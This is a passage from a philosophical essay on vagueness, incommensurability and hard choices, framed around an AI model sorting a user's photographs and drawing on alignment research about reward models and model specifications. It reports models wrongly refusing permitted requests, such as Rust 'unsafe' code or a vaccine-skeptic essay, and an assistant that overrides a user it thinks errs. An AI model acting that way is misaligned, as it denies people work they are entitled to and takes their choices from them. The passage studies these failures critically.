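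A more serious difficulty is that the argument looks like a sorites. Improving the landscape from 1 to 9 takes 80 steps, as many as it took to "prove" that Mara's worst photograph was worth keeping. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that if "comparable with" is vague, the chaining argument is most plausibly a sorites, and if it is precise, the argument either assumes what it is meant to prove or will persuade nobody who doubts it.

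Chang had anticipated this worry. She noted that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, 0 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another, so every number we reach this way is a natural number. She also suggested that "comparable" may not be vague, because things don't seem to be more or less comparable. But we accept the argument about numbers because the rule for adding 1 is part of what natural numbers are, and nothing similar guarantees that a small change preserves comparability. A sudden loss of comparability at a quality of 6 seems odd, but so did a sudden end to "worth keeping". The chaining argument therefore needs independent support for the claim that hard comparisons are not borderline cases, and Chang tries to supply it.

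### Incommensurability as vagueness

John Broome's *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997) gave the best-known argument that incommensurable options are borderline cases of "better than". He asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive. The answer depends on size, importance in the landscape, technical achievement and other things, none of which has an exact weight. Broome thinks this makes "more impressive than" vague, and that "better than" is vague in the same way.

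His argument starts from a series like the one above, in which we compare the portrait with each landscape in turn. The landscapes at the top are better than the portrait, and those at the bottom are worse. In the middle, it might be false that the landscape is better and also false that the portrait is better. Broome calls this *hard* indeterminacy, and both incomparability and parity are hard in this sense. Or it might be neither true nor false that the landscape is better, and likewise for the portrait. Broome calls this *soft* indeterminacy, and it is just vagueness.

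It would be natural to expect a hard zone with blurred edges, and Broome argues that this is impossible. Take a landscape in the blur at the upper edge. The portrait is definitely not better than this landscape, but it is neither true nor false that the landscape is better than the portrait. Broome then applies what he calls the collapsing principle:

*If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.*

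So the landscape is better than the portrait, which means it was never in the blur. The same is true of every landscape at the edge, so there is no blur, and a hard zone must have sharp boundaries. Broome finds such boundaries incredible because nobody could detect where they are, and he concludes that the whole zone is vague.

Broome defends the principle with an example in which Canberra will name a suburb after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, Broome says the suburb should clearly go to Exe. He concludes that Exe must be greater, since the prize is for being greater. This argument is not conclusive, because Exe may simply be the safer choice. Wye cannot be the greater of the two, and that could be reason enough to choose Exe even if it is unclear whether Exe is greater.

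There are also direct counterexamples to the collapsing principle, including one by Erik Carlson that Elson recounts in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric, and it is indeterminate whether rhetoric counts towards being a good philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. Broome replied that the example assumes this kind of indeterminacy is possible, which is the point in dispute.

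Elson's own example is harder to reject. It compares sets of men by how many tall men they contain. Set A has ten tall men, set B has ten tall men and one who is borderline tall, and set C has eleven tall men. A definitely doesn't have more tall men than B, but it is unclear whether B has more than A. The collapsing principle then implies that B has more, so the eleventh man in B is tall. By the same reasoning, C has more tall men than B, so that man is not tall, which is a contradiction.

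Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), accepts that Elson has shown the collapsing principle to be false as a general law, but thinks it may still hold for most ordinary comparisons because Elson's examples are contrived. *A more plausible collapsing principle* (Herlitz and Andersson, 2018) proposes a weaker version designed to escape such counterexamples. Its conclusion is only that *x* is at least as good as *y*, which is still enough to rule out a hard zone. Broome sees no reason to believe the weaker version once the original has failed. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009), had already built a formal model in which "better than" is vague and some options are also incommensurable, so vagueness and incommensurability seem logically compatible.

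Elson still agrees with Broome that incommensurability is vagueness, and Broome now supports the view in other ways. One is that the middle of the series seems to have a gradient. The landscape with a quality of 9.2 seems a little closer to beating the portrait than the one with a quality of 9. Vagueness in Mara's weight would explain this, because the improved landscape wins at every weight up to about 0.545, while the original wins only up to about 0.538. On the hard view, both are simply "not better and not worse". Broome admits that a defender of hard incommensurability could add a gradient by other means, so this is evidence for his view, not proof.

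### Can a coin settle it?

In her most influential reply to the vagueness view, Chang imagines that Jack knows all the relevant facts and has to classify Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, as bald or not bald, when nothing depends on the result. Jack may choose either answer, even by flipping a coin, and if Jill chooses the other, they don't really disagree. But suppose Jack has to say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. A coin would be the wrong way to decide, and if Jill gave the opposite answer, they would have something to argue about. Chang says that an arbitrary decision in a hard case like this leaves a *resolutional remainder*, meaning that the question of how the two things compare is still open.

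She recognizes that the two situations may have the same structure. A vague word has several acceptable precise meanings, and a hard comparison has several acceptable weightings. But she thinks people really disagree when they weigh originality against clarity differently, and don't when they draw the line for "bald" in different places. Chang and Broome can both accept the range from 0.4 to 0.6 for Mara's album. They disagree about what the range means, so the arithmetic can't show which of them is right.

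Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, defends Broome's side. He holds that when values conflict in this way, it is indeterminate how much each one weighs. In his numerical version of the choice between the two charities, a gift would do 20 units of good at the arts charity or 25 at the homelessness charity. The weight of the arts lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the two weights sum to 1. The homelessness charity wins by 15 to 8 if the arts weigh 0.4, and the arts charity wins by 12 to 10 if they weigh 0.6. Adding a small bonus of 1 to the arts score changes these results to 15 to 9 and 13 to 10, so the winner still depends on the weight. Vague weights therefore explain why a small improvement to one option doesn't settle a hard choice.

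To explain the remainder, Williams argues that Chang chose an example in which nothing was at stake. He describes Alpha, who is about to enter a cabinet that will scramble her mind and body so thoroughly that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, will be Alpha. Alpha will receive some luxuries, and she must choose whether Omega or a stranger called Beta does forced labour in return. Omega would have to work twice as hard for twice as long. Alpha should choose Omega if they are the same person, because she should do the labour herself, but otherwise she should choose Beta, who would suffer less. The only difficulty is whether Alpha is Omega, so no values conflict. Yet cutting Beta's labour from a day to 23 hours wouldn't settle the matter, flipping a coin seems callous, and two people who chose differently would think that they disagreed.

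Williams also explains why the question stays open. Someone who chooses Omega commits herself to the judgement that Alpha is Omega, although she has no grounds for it. Another person in the same position could commit himself to the opposite judgement by the same method. Each must think the other is wrong, and so must admit that their shared method is unreliable. When the stakes are high, it is natural for them to keep wondering whether they did the right thing.

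Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), responds that this explains a feeling, while the remainder she means is a fact about the comparison. The remainder doesn't depend on high stakes. If a teacher arbitrarily declares Timmy's finger painting more beautiful than Tommy's, the question of which is more beautiful remains unsettled, even though nobody much cares. Chang adds that if the vagueness theorist replies that some vague questions can't be settled arbitrarily, it is unclear what calling them vague explains.

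Her finger paintings show that Williams's appeal to stakes is incomplete. But her claim that a stipulation always settles a vague question seems too strong. The guest who was borderline drunk when he promised to vote for Mary can't settle whether the promise binds him just by stipulating that he was sober. It seems more likely that a stipulation works when we only want a usable boundary for a word, and fails when something we care about for its own sake depends on the answer. "Bald" is usually the first kind of case, and "better" is nearly always the second. If so, the remainder is real, but it doesn't show that hard comparisons differ in kind from borderline cases.

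### Changing one's mind at a cost

Suppose on Monday Mara compares the portrait with the improved landscape, chooses the portrait, and deletes the improved file. On Tuesday she compares the portrait with the original landscape and chooses the landscape. Neither choice looks wrong on its own, but she has ended up with the landscape at a quality of 9 when she could have had it at 9.2.

If her standard contains a single vague weight, *w*, her two choices can't both be acceptable. Monday's is acceptable only if *w* is at least 6/11 (about 0.545), and Tuesday's only if *w* is at most 7/13 (about 0.538). Broome reaches the same conclusion about one of Jean-Paul Sartre's students in occupied France, who had to choose between staying with his mother and trying to join the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain and the next day accepts a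 more dangerous one. Broome holds that one of the two choices must have been wrong, though there is usually no answer to which. Williams concludes that choosing in one hard case limits what a person can coherently choose in later ones.

Chang thinks this misunderstands hard choices. Someone might choose interior design over banking, then leave design for a banking job without the bonus she was first offered. Chang calls the loss "normative leakage" and considers it rationally permissible, because hard choices let people change the direction of their lives. She adds that a person can sometimes create a new reason for an option by committing herself to it. Constructivists about gaps take this idea further.

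Like Chang, Broome allows the student to regret his first choice and reverse it at a loss. They differ only over whether there must have been a mistake somewhere in the sequence, as Broome insists. For Mara's album, Broome's diagnosis is more convincing if her outlook was the same on both days. If she spent the evening between them reading her grandmother's letters and came to see the portrait differently, her standard may have changed. If so, neither view requires her choices to fit a single weight.

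### One treatment for both kinds of gap

The assistant has two unresolved decisions. What it does with the photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 depends on Mara's threshold, and which picture gets the last place in the album depends on her weight. On the vagueness view, these are the same kind of gap. The assistant can try every threshold and weight that fits her judgements, act where they all agree, and follow one policy where they don't. On Chang's view, the assistant may pick any acceptable threshold for the first photograph, but picking a weight at random would not show which picture is better for the album.

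Much of this difference disappears in practice. Chang allows people to choose arbitrarily in a hard case when they have an outside reason, such as lack of time or very low stakes. She can equally say that the harm of deleting a picture forever is an outside reason to take care over a borderline one. Williams would take the same care, because for him the stakes matter in both cases. An assistant could therefore treat the two gaps alike without settling the dispute first, as long as it considered what Mara could lose.

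The assistant would have to choose between the vagueness and parity views when learning from what Mara does next. Suppose she sees both pictures and puts the portrait in the album. If the vagueness view is right, the assistant can treat her choice as a sign that memory has a weight of at least 7/13, and use the narrower range of about 0.54 to 0.6 for her other photographs. If the pictures were on a par, she may have chosen the portrait without giving memory any particular weight. An assistant using the narrower range would then delete some fine landscapes because of a decision that was only about her grandmother.

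## Telling a gap from ignorance or indifference

Suppose Mara looks at both pictures and gives the last place in her album to the landscape. She may prefer it. She may be indifferent, because the two pictures tie by her standard, and have simply taken one. She may have found no verdict and picked the landscape arbitrarily because the album needed a picture. Or she may have started with no preference and formed one as she looked. In each case, the assistant sees only that the landscape is in the album.

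Picking the landscape would show that her weight for memory is below 7/13 only if she really preferred it. An arbitrary pick would not narrow the range, and a preference she formed on the spot may be no evidence of the standard behind her first 200 judgements. She may also have hesitated only because she didn't know something about the pictures, such as where she took the landscape.

### The Identification Problem

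In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang argues that current AI agents cannot tell when options are incommensurable, which he calls the Identification Problem. He focuses mainly on agents that pursue several objectives by optimizing, and considers three signals that might seem to reveal a gap.

The most common design adds the objectives together with fixed weights. A self-driving car's planner, for example, combines safety, comfort and progress into one score and takes the path with the best score. If Mara's assistant fixed her weight at 0.5, the landscape would score 5.5 and the portrait 5.0. A photograph with *Q* = 6 and *M* = 5 would also score 5.5, and one with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 would score 5.0. This second comparison is easy, because the photograph with the higher *Q* wins at every weight. But the margin is the same in both comparisons, so the assistant can't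 use it to tell which one is a gap.

Another design finds the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The landscape and the portrait are both on the frontier, since each scores higher on one feature. If the portrait had *M* = 3 instead of 8, it would still be on the frontier, but it would score at least 2.2 points below the landscape at every weight in Mara's range. Two options on the frontier can also be equally good, as photographs scoring (6, 4) and (4, 6) on *Q* and *M* would be with a weight of exactly 0.5.

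The last signal is *entropy*, which measures how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the possible outputs. An even split between two pictures might indicate a gap. It might also mean that the pictures tie, as Mara's two nearly identical frames do, or that the assistant cannot tell who is in one of them.

Wang's conclusion holds for each signal taken alone, but an assistant that kept Mara's whole range of weights could detect the gap in her album. Wang sketches an agent built on this idea and thinks the problem may be solvable.

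He draws three consequences for alignment. The *blockage problem* is that an agent that needs one correct way of weighing fairness against efficiency may have none to find, because several ways may be acceptable, even to experts who agree about everything. The *unreliability problem* is that an agent trained on people's choices learns arbitrary picks as if they were preferences. The *untrustworthiness problem* is that we may distrust a machine that never finds a choice hard, just as we would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had chosen between his mother and the Free French without difficulty.

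The last of these is the least convincing, since a system could learn to express hesitation without getting better at recognizing when a choice is hard. The unreliability problem matters most for Mara, because every pick the assistant mistakes for a preference can change what it deletes. Wang does not want agents to stop at every gap, since a car that handed each hard choice back to its driver would be dangerous.

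### Could a language model label the gaps?

Wang treats language models separately. He argues that a chatbot that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona is predicting text, not weighing up two holidays. He accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which options people find incommensurable, but he doubts that this is feasible. Records of behaviour rarely distinguish a gap from a tie or from uncertainty. Few people have the concept of incommensurability, so adding an "incommensurable" box to a questionnaire would not help much. A few experts could fill in the box properly, but they would not represent everyone else.

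These are obstacles to collecting data, and they don't show that a model couldn't learn from good data. The second obstacle is also less serious than it looks, because people can reveal a gap without having a word for it. An experimenter can infer the gap from their answers to several simple questions. This takes more effort than asking one question about each pair, but it doesn't require training in philosophy. The worry about experts applies to a system that serves a whole population, and much less to an assistant that asks Mara about her own pictures.

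Wang adds that a model which labelled gaps correctly would still only be predicting human patterns, which is very different from deliberating about the options. But an extrapolator's task is to predict, so if the assistant correctly predicts that Mara would find no verdict, it has found the gap.

Wang knows of no study that settles whether models can do this, so his "not in practice" is a prediction. In most of the experiments he reviews, the researchers assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. A fair test would first establish which pairs of options are gaps for a group of people by asking them repeated questions, and then score a model's predictions on pairs it had not seen.

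### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Economists call preferences *incomplete* if they contain gaps. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) looked for such gaps by asking 55 people, most of them business and economics students, to choose between two urns of red and black balls. Participants won €15 if they drew a ball of their chosen colour. They knew what the first urn held, and over 21 choices its red balls fell from 100 to none in steps of five. The second urn always held 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Participants could also say they were indifferent, and a fair random device then chose for them.

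Someone with complete preferences should be indifferent at most once, because removing five winning balls makes the first urn worse. This is the small-improvement argument applied to a whole list of choices. The researchers excluded 20 people who made plainly bad choices at the ends of the list, such as turning down a certain win. Of the remaining 35, 48% said they were indifferent at least twice, and more than a third at least three times.

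Two further experiments make carelessness an unlikely explanation. In one, a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and 90% of participants used the indifferent option at most once. In the other, the unknown urn's prize rose to €20, and participants used the option more often at points where the known urn offered better odds, as the theory of incomplete preferences predicts.

The indifferent option was in effect a coin toss, so people who enjoy leaving things to chance might also have chosen it repeatedly. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed a task to separate the two explanations. Only about half of all participants had shown the pattern. Of these, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, about a third behaved as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both descriptions. The clear evidence of incompleteness therefore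 comes from roughly a quarter of all participants.

Even these gaps came from ignorance. The participants had no trouble valuing €15, but they could not settle on one estimate of what the second urn held, and looking inside would have told them. Mara's case is different if she knows everything relevant about both pictures and still cannot rank them.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, come closer to her case. They estimated people's preferences from their answers about monetary gambles and paid them according to those estimates instead of their individual choices. In the May 2022 draft, 39% of participants expressed incompleteness. The level was about the same among people who were certain of their beliefs and in a version of the experiment with objective odds, so the researchers attribute most of it to imprecise tastes. A later version of the paper adds that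 people expressed incompleteness only rarely, and that forcing them to choose produced more inconsistencies and reversals.

This is hard to reconcile with Cettolin and Riedl's control experiment, in which repeated indifference nearly vanished once people knew the odds. A sure €7.50 may be easier to compare with a gamble than another gamble is. People who cannot compare two things may also be reluctant to call themselves "indifferent", the only word Cettolin and Riedl offered them.

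In Danan and Ziegelmeyer's *Are preferences incomplete?*, participants could postpone a choice between a gamble and a sure amount to a later session, and some did so even at a small cost. Two-thirds of those whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness in their preferences. Cettolin and Riedl point out that treating postponement as a sign of incompleteness assumes a link between being unable to compare options and wanting to keep them open. Someone may also postpone a choice because they expect to know more later.

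Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. Those who could defer chose more consistently, although the difference shrank as the experiment went on, perhaps because people who had to choose were learning their own preferences. For most of those who deferred, a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice did. Deferring seems to have prevented many inconsistent choices, but the study does not show why any particular person deferred.

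People sometimes hesitate because they are indifferent, not because their standards have a gap. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which 138 people could choose several items from a menu. Anyone who chose the whole menu could receive a random item from it. Anyone who chose only part of it could choose again later, but lost money if the final choice fell outside the earlier selection. Choosing the whole menu therefore risked a worse item only for someone who was not indifferent among the items. Most participants were indifferent at least once.

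### Experiments on borderline cases

Bonini and colleagues (1999), in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, asked some Italian students for the smallest height at which it is true to call a man tall, and asked others for the greatest height at which it is false. The first average was higher than the second, leaving a range of heights between them. The researchers attribute this range to ignorance. They argue that people treat "tall" as if it had an exact boundary they can't locate, and would rather leave a case unclassified than say something false about it.

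Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 people a picture of five men of different heights. For the man of middle height, 46% said it was true that he was tall and 25% said it was true that he was not tall, so at least 29% accepted neither sentence. 54% accepted that he was neither tall nor not tall, and 45% accepted that he was both. Participants could answer "can't tell", but fewer than one in ten did for either of the first two sentences.

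In *Contradictions at the Borders* (2011), David Ripley found a similar pattern with a circle and a square at seven distances from each other. People agreed most with sentences such as "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square" when the distance was intermediate.

These experiments show that people treat borderline cases differently from clear ones, but not whether the word has a hidden boundary. The low number of "can't tell" answers counts somewhat against Bonini's explanation, but people can act on a hidden boundary without thinking of themselves as ignorant. We also can't take "neither" as a literal report that there is no verdict, since nearly as many people accepted "both".

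The results do suggest that the assistant would do better to ask Mara, at different times, whether the photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 is worth keeping and whether it is one to delete. She may say no to both questions, which is evidence of a borderline case. If the assistant asks only whether the photograph is worth keeping, it will get a yes or a no and miss that evidence.

### What forced comparisons leave out

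Developers often train language models on forced comparisons. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A *reward model* then learns to give each answer a number, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with high numbers. The usual assumption is that a person picks answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)),

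where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a larger difference makes the choice more predictable.

Suppose Mara has no settled weight for memory. Each time someone makes her choose between the landscape and the portrait, she uses a weight that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. She picks the landscape whenever the weight is below 7/13, which happens nine times in 13. The reward model fits this by scoring the landscape about 0.81 above the portrait. It would give the same scores if it were trained on the choices of someone who mildly but definitely preferred the landscape and sometimes made mistakes.

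*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. It considers a fully rational person who values things in two ways and, when forced to compare, combines the two with a weight that varies a little each time. To a system learning from her choices, she looks like someone with a single set of values who makes errors.

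In their model, the noise in a comparison, which looks like error, is proportional to how far the difference on the first value is from the difference on the second. The landscape beats the portrait by 7 on quality and loses by 6 on memory, so the noise is proportional to 13. If one photograph beats another by 2 on both features, the noise is zero. Errors that cluster where quality and memory conflict therefore suggest that the weight Mara gives each is unsettled. If she also errs when one photograph is slightly better on both features, she may be tired or unable to see such small differences. Forced comparisons mix these sources of error, and an assistant can separate them only if it records the photographs' features as well as her choices.

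Benavoli and colleagues also show that forced comparisons can make an assistant less willing to let the person decide. If the assistant is certain that it knows Mara's values and thinks she often errs, it will expect to do better by choosing for her. If she is rational, letting her say that two options are incomparable removes this effect. Benavoli and colleagues call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start", but their result supports that verdict less when the assistant tracks its own uncertainty, because it may then still have reason to defer to her.

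In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to rewards that give each option a single number, which rules out incommensurable pairs. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure one without political freedom. They suggest recording several values separately or giving each option a range. They also propose modelling human decisions in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each value, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. The second stage can leave some pairs unranked, so an arbitrary choice at the third stage need not count as a preference.

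Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ultimately align AI systems with norms for their social roles, such as the norms of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. Wang replies that these norms can leave options incommensurable too.

### When models or principles disagree

Researchers have begun to measure how often written principles fail to settle a case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from two datasets used to train AI systems to be safe. For each pair, they asked the language model GPT-4o which answer each of 21 principles favoured. The principles included being helpful and rejecting cruelty. They call the result a *consensus* if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, a *conflict* if two principles favour different answers, and *indifference* if no principle favours either.

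Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. A conflict is not necessarily a gap, since one principle may clearly outweigh the other, just as the landscape clearly beats a portrait with little memory value. The researchers' "indifference" doesn't imply a tie either, because the two answers may differ in some way that the 21 principles don't mention.

Even where there was a consensus, the human labels went against it in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14–20% in the other. GPT-4o's choices did so in less than 1% of cases, which is unsurprising because its judgements had defined the consensus. Buyl and colleagues call the human labels that went against the consensus arbitrary, and a 2026 follow-up, *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, describes them as cases of misreading or ignoring the principles. But the labellers had not worked from these 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged what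 some principles favoured. The 28.9% therefore mixes human error, GPT-4o's errors and considerations that the list left out.

Another way to search for gaps is to look for requests on which AI models disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. The study collected answers from 12 models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged widely on more than 70,000 requests.

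The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. Three models, including one of the five under test, judged the answers, and an answer failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed little, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If very different answers all fail, the instructions may be at fault. The researchers found cases where the specification required models both to assume good intentions and to avoid harm, and neither helping nor refusing satisfied both requirements.

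Other figures from the study point to error. In a sample of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, at least one model failed on 82.1% and all five failed on only 5.1%, so on about 77% some models passed and others failed. We would expect this if the specification had an answer and some models got it wrong. Some refusals were plainly mistakes, such as refusing to write code with Rust's "unsafe" feature, which is a normal part of that programming language. The judges are not fully reliable either. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed, for example, over a model that declined to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis.

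Agreement between models can also mislead. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers read the specification as allowing it. In another case, every model followed the specification by refusing to explain how to build a gun at home, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The specification had no guidance on which response was better.

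Mara could have several different models sort her photographs and look first at the ones they disagree on. This would be an easy way to decide what to check, but it would not show her why the models disagree. Two models may apply different weights that both fit her 200 judgements, or one may have misidentified her grandmother as a stranger. They may also agree on the machine-made birthday picture only because both treat it as an ordinary photograph.

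### Four tests for a gap

If Mara has time to help, the assistant can test the album choice in four ways: by repeating the question, offering "neither" as an answer, slightly improving one picture, and supplying information. The table shows what to expect if she answers honestly and her standard doesn't change.

| Mara's situation | Repeat the question | Offer "neither" | Improve the landscape slightly | Supply information |
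|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the landscape | Landscape again | She declines | Landscape | Landscape, unless the facts change her view |
| The pictures tie | Either picture | She accepts | Landscape | No change, unless the facts break the tie |
| There is a gap | Either picture | She accepts | Still either picture | Still either picture |
| She lacks a relevant fact | Either picture | She may accept | Perhaps still either picture | One picture wins |

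Repeating the question once is not enough. If Mara picks the landscape nine times in 13, she will give the same answer twice in a row 57% of the time and four times in a row 24% of the time, provided she isn't just remembering what she said before. The assistant should therefore leave a few days between questions and mix the pair in with others.

The extrapolator can also ask Mara how much a landscape of the same quality would have to remind her of people and events to be as good as the portrait, instead of asking which picture is better. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews evidence that this method, called *matching*, gives systematically different results from direct choice. If Mara's answer depends on the method, she may have no clear preference, or one of the questions may have misled her.

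"Neither" should be split into two answers, each with a real consequence. If Mara says "either will do", the assistant fills the place at random. If she says "I can't tell which is better", the assistant leaves it empty for now. Mara could also give the second answer just to avoid thinking, so it is only weak evidence of a gap.

The small improvement helps distinguish a gap from a tie. Before using it, the assistant should check that Mara prefers the landscape with a quality of 9.2 to the original. If she can't see the difference, her failure to switch isn't evidence either way. If she prefers the improved version but still can't rank it against the portrait, the original landscape and the portrait probably weren't tied.

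New information can show that an apparent gap was ignorance. Suppose the assistant finds that the landscape is of the village where Mara's grandmother was born, and this raises its memory value from 2 to 4. The landscape now beats the portrait by 7.0 to 4.4 if the weight is 0.4, and by 6.0 to 5.6 if the weight is 0.6, so Mara no longer needs a precise weight to choose.

If the landscape shows nowhere in particular, Mara may know everything about both pictures and still be unable to choose, even after the small improvement. But her weight might be exactly 0.52, even if neither she nor anyone else could discover it. The landscape would then be better by her standard, and she could still give the same answers to all four tests as someone with no exact weight.

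## Epistemicism: there is an answer, but it is unknown

Epistemicists believe that a vague standard has a sharp boundary and that nobody can know where it lies. On this view Mara has an exact weight, which may well be 0.52, and an exact threshold. If her threshold is 4.97, the photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 is worth keeping. In the sorites series, photograph 41, which scores 5.0, is then the last one worth keeping, although Mara can see no difference between it and photograph 42.

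Timothy Williamson gave the best-known defence of this view in *Vagueness* (1994). Domosławski (2022) divides the defence into three stages. Williamson argues first that vague words have sharp boundaries, then that these boundaries could easily have been in slightly different places, and finally that this is why we can't know where they are.

### From logic to sharp boundaries

Williamson starts from classical logic, the logic that mathematicians use. Together with some natural assumptions about truth, it implies *bivalence*, the principle that every statement is either true or false. He adds that anyone who denies bivalence ends up in a contradiction. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, lay out this argument line by line. Applied to photograph 41, it runs:

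1. Neither "photograph 41 is worth keeping" nor "photograph 41 is not worth keeping" is true.
2. The first statement is true if and only if photograph 41 is worth keeping, and the second is true if and only if it is not.
3. Therefore, it is not the case that photograph 41 either is or is not worth keeping.
4. Therefore, photograph 41 is not worth keeping, and it is also not the case that it is not worth keeping.

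Line 4 is a contradiction. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says an epistemicist would like to conclude that the idea of a borderline case is incoherent if it means a case where neither statement is true. Epistemicists can still use the term for a case where one of the statements is true and we can't know which.

Pelletier and Stainton reject line 2. Someone who thinks photograph 41's status is indeterminate will agree that if a statement is true, things are as it says, but will not accept the reverse. For this person, "photograph 41 is worth keeping" is indeterminate, while "it is true that photograph 41 is worth keeping" is false, so we can't swap one for the other to reach line 3. This person could also reject line 1 by using "not" to mean "anything other than true", which would make the second statement in line 1 true.

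These replies show that we can deny bivalence without contradicting ourselves, but we then have to hold that calling a statement true adds something to making it, and it is hard to see what. Williamson can also argue, more modestly, that classical logic is simpler and more powerful than its rivals and has a better record. Pelletier and Stainton answer that hidden boundaries bring complications too. If meanings can shift without anyone noticing, a word might mean one thing in the premises of an argument and something else in its conclusion.

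The best argument for epistemicism may be that its rivals have hidden boundaries too. Suppose some photographs in the series are neither worth keeping nor not worth keeping. There is still a last photograph that is truly worth keeping and a first that is truly not worth keeping, and nobody can say which they are. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, shows that degrees of truth don't help, because there would be a last photograph for which "worth keeping" is completely true. Anyone who rejects epistemicism because an unknowable boundary is absurd has the same reason to reject these theories.

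### Margins for error

Suppose someone judges the height of a distant 20-metre tree by eye. She can know that it is over 10 metres tall. If she believes that it is over 19.9 metres, she is right only by luck, since she would have believed the same about a tree 20 centimetres shorter. Knowledge requires a *margin for error*, meaning that she knows something only if it would still be true in situations very similar to her own.

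The boundary of a vague word could easily have been elsewhere. Williamson assumes that what a word means depends on the whole pattern of its use. If people had used "heap" slightly differently, its boundary would have been slightly different, and nobody would have noticed. So someone who correctly guesses the smallest number of grains in a heap has a lucky belief, not knowledge. *The End of Vagueness* (Kerr and Scharp, 2022) lists three further obstacles to knowing the boundary that Williamson mentions: we don't know the full pattern of use, we don't know how use determines meaning, and some of the uses are mistakes.

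Williamson applies this to individuals too. What you mean by "thin" depends on more than what you would say in your present mood, and "you have no way of surveying the whole" of your own use. Suppose Mara's threshold is 4.97, but small differences in her habits could easily have shifted it by up to 0.3 in either direction. She can know that a photograph scoring 5.4 is worth keeping, because it would pass even if her threshold were 5.27. A photograph scoring 5 passes at 4.97 but would fail at 5.27, so if she believes it is worth keeping, she is right by luck. She also can't know that the margin is exactly 0.3, so she can't tell exactly which photographs she knows are worth keeping.

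### What could fix the boundary?

Most people who reject epistemicism do so because nothing in our use of a word seems to give it a sharp boundary. Henry Jackman's *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness* illustrates this with an invented word, "bink", which someone casually coins for a shade of pink often found on houses in Bermuda. An epistemicist seems forced to say that the speaker has immediately and unknowingly given "bink" a perfectly precise boundary.

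Williamson replies that meaning can depend on use even if there is no method for calculating meaning from use. The dependence may be "unsurveyably chaotic", and the boundary need not fall where most speakers change their minds. When use favours neither side, he holds that a statement is false because use does not make it true. So if people's use of "heap" is evenly balanced for some pile of sand, the pile is not a heap.

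This rule may preserve bivalence, but it gives no insight into what Mara cares about. Suppose her dispositions are exactly balanced over whether the photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 is worth keeping. By Williamson's rule, it is not. But if she is just as evenly balanced about calling it "disposable", it is not disposable either. An assistant would then delete the photograph if told to delete whatever is not worth keeping, but keep it if told to delete whatever is disposable.

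MacFarlane has a different objection, that the meaning of a word like "large" leaves the speaker free to draw the line. He imagines a row of apples of different sizes. A speaker can correctly ask for "the large apple", which treats only the biggest as large, or for "a few of the large apples", which treats several as large. Speakers intend their hearers to recognize what they have in mind, but they almost never have an exact size in mind. MacFarlane concludes that a conversation contains only constraints, such as "this apple counts and that one doesn't", and that narrowing them does not reveal a hidden line.

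If he is right, Mara's 200 judgements limit her threshold to between 4.5 and 5.5, and there is nothing more to discover within that range. But his argument is about what people communicate, and Mara's standard includes dispositions she has never tried to communicate. An epistemicist could say that those dispositions fix the threshold, but would then have to explain how.

### Keeping or deleting under uncertainty

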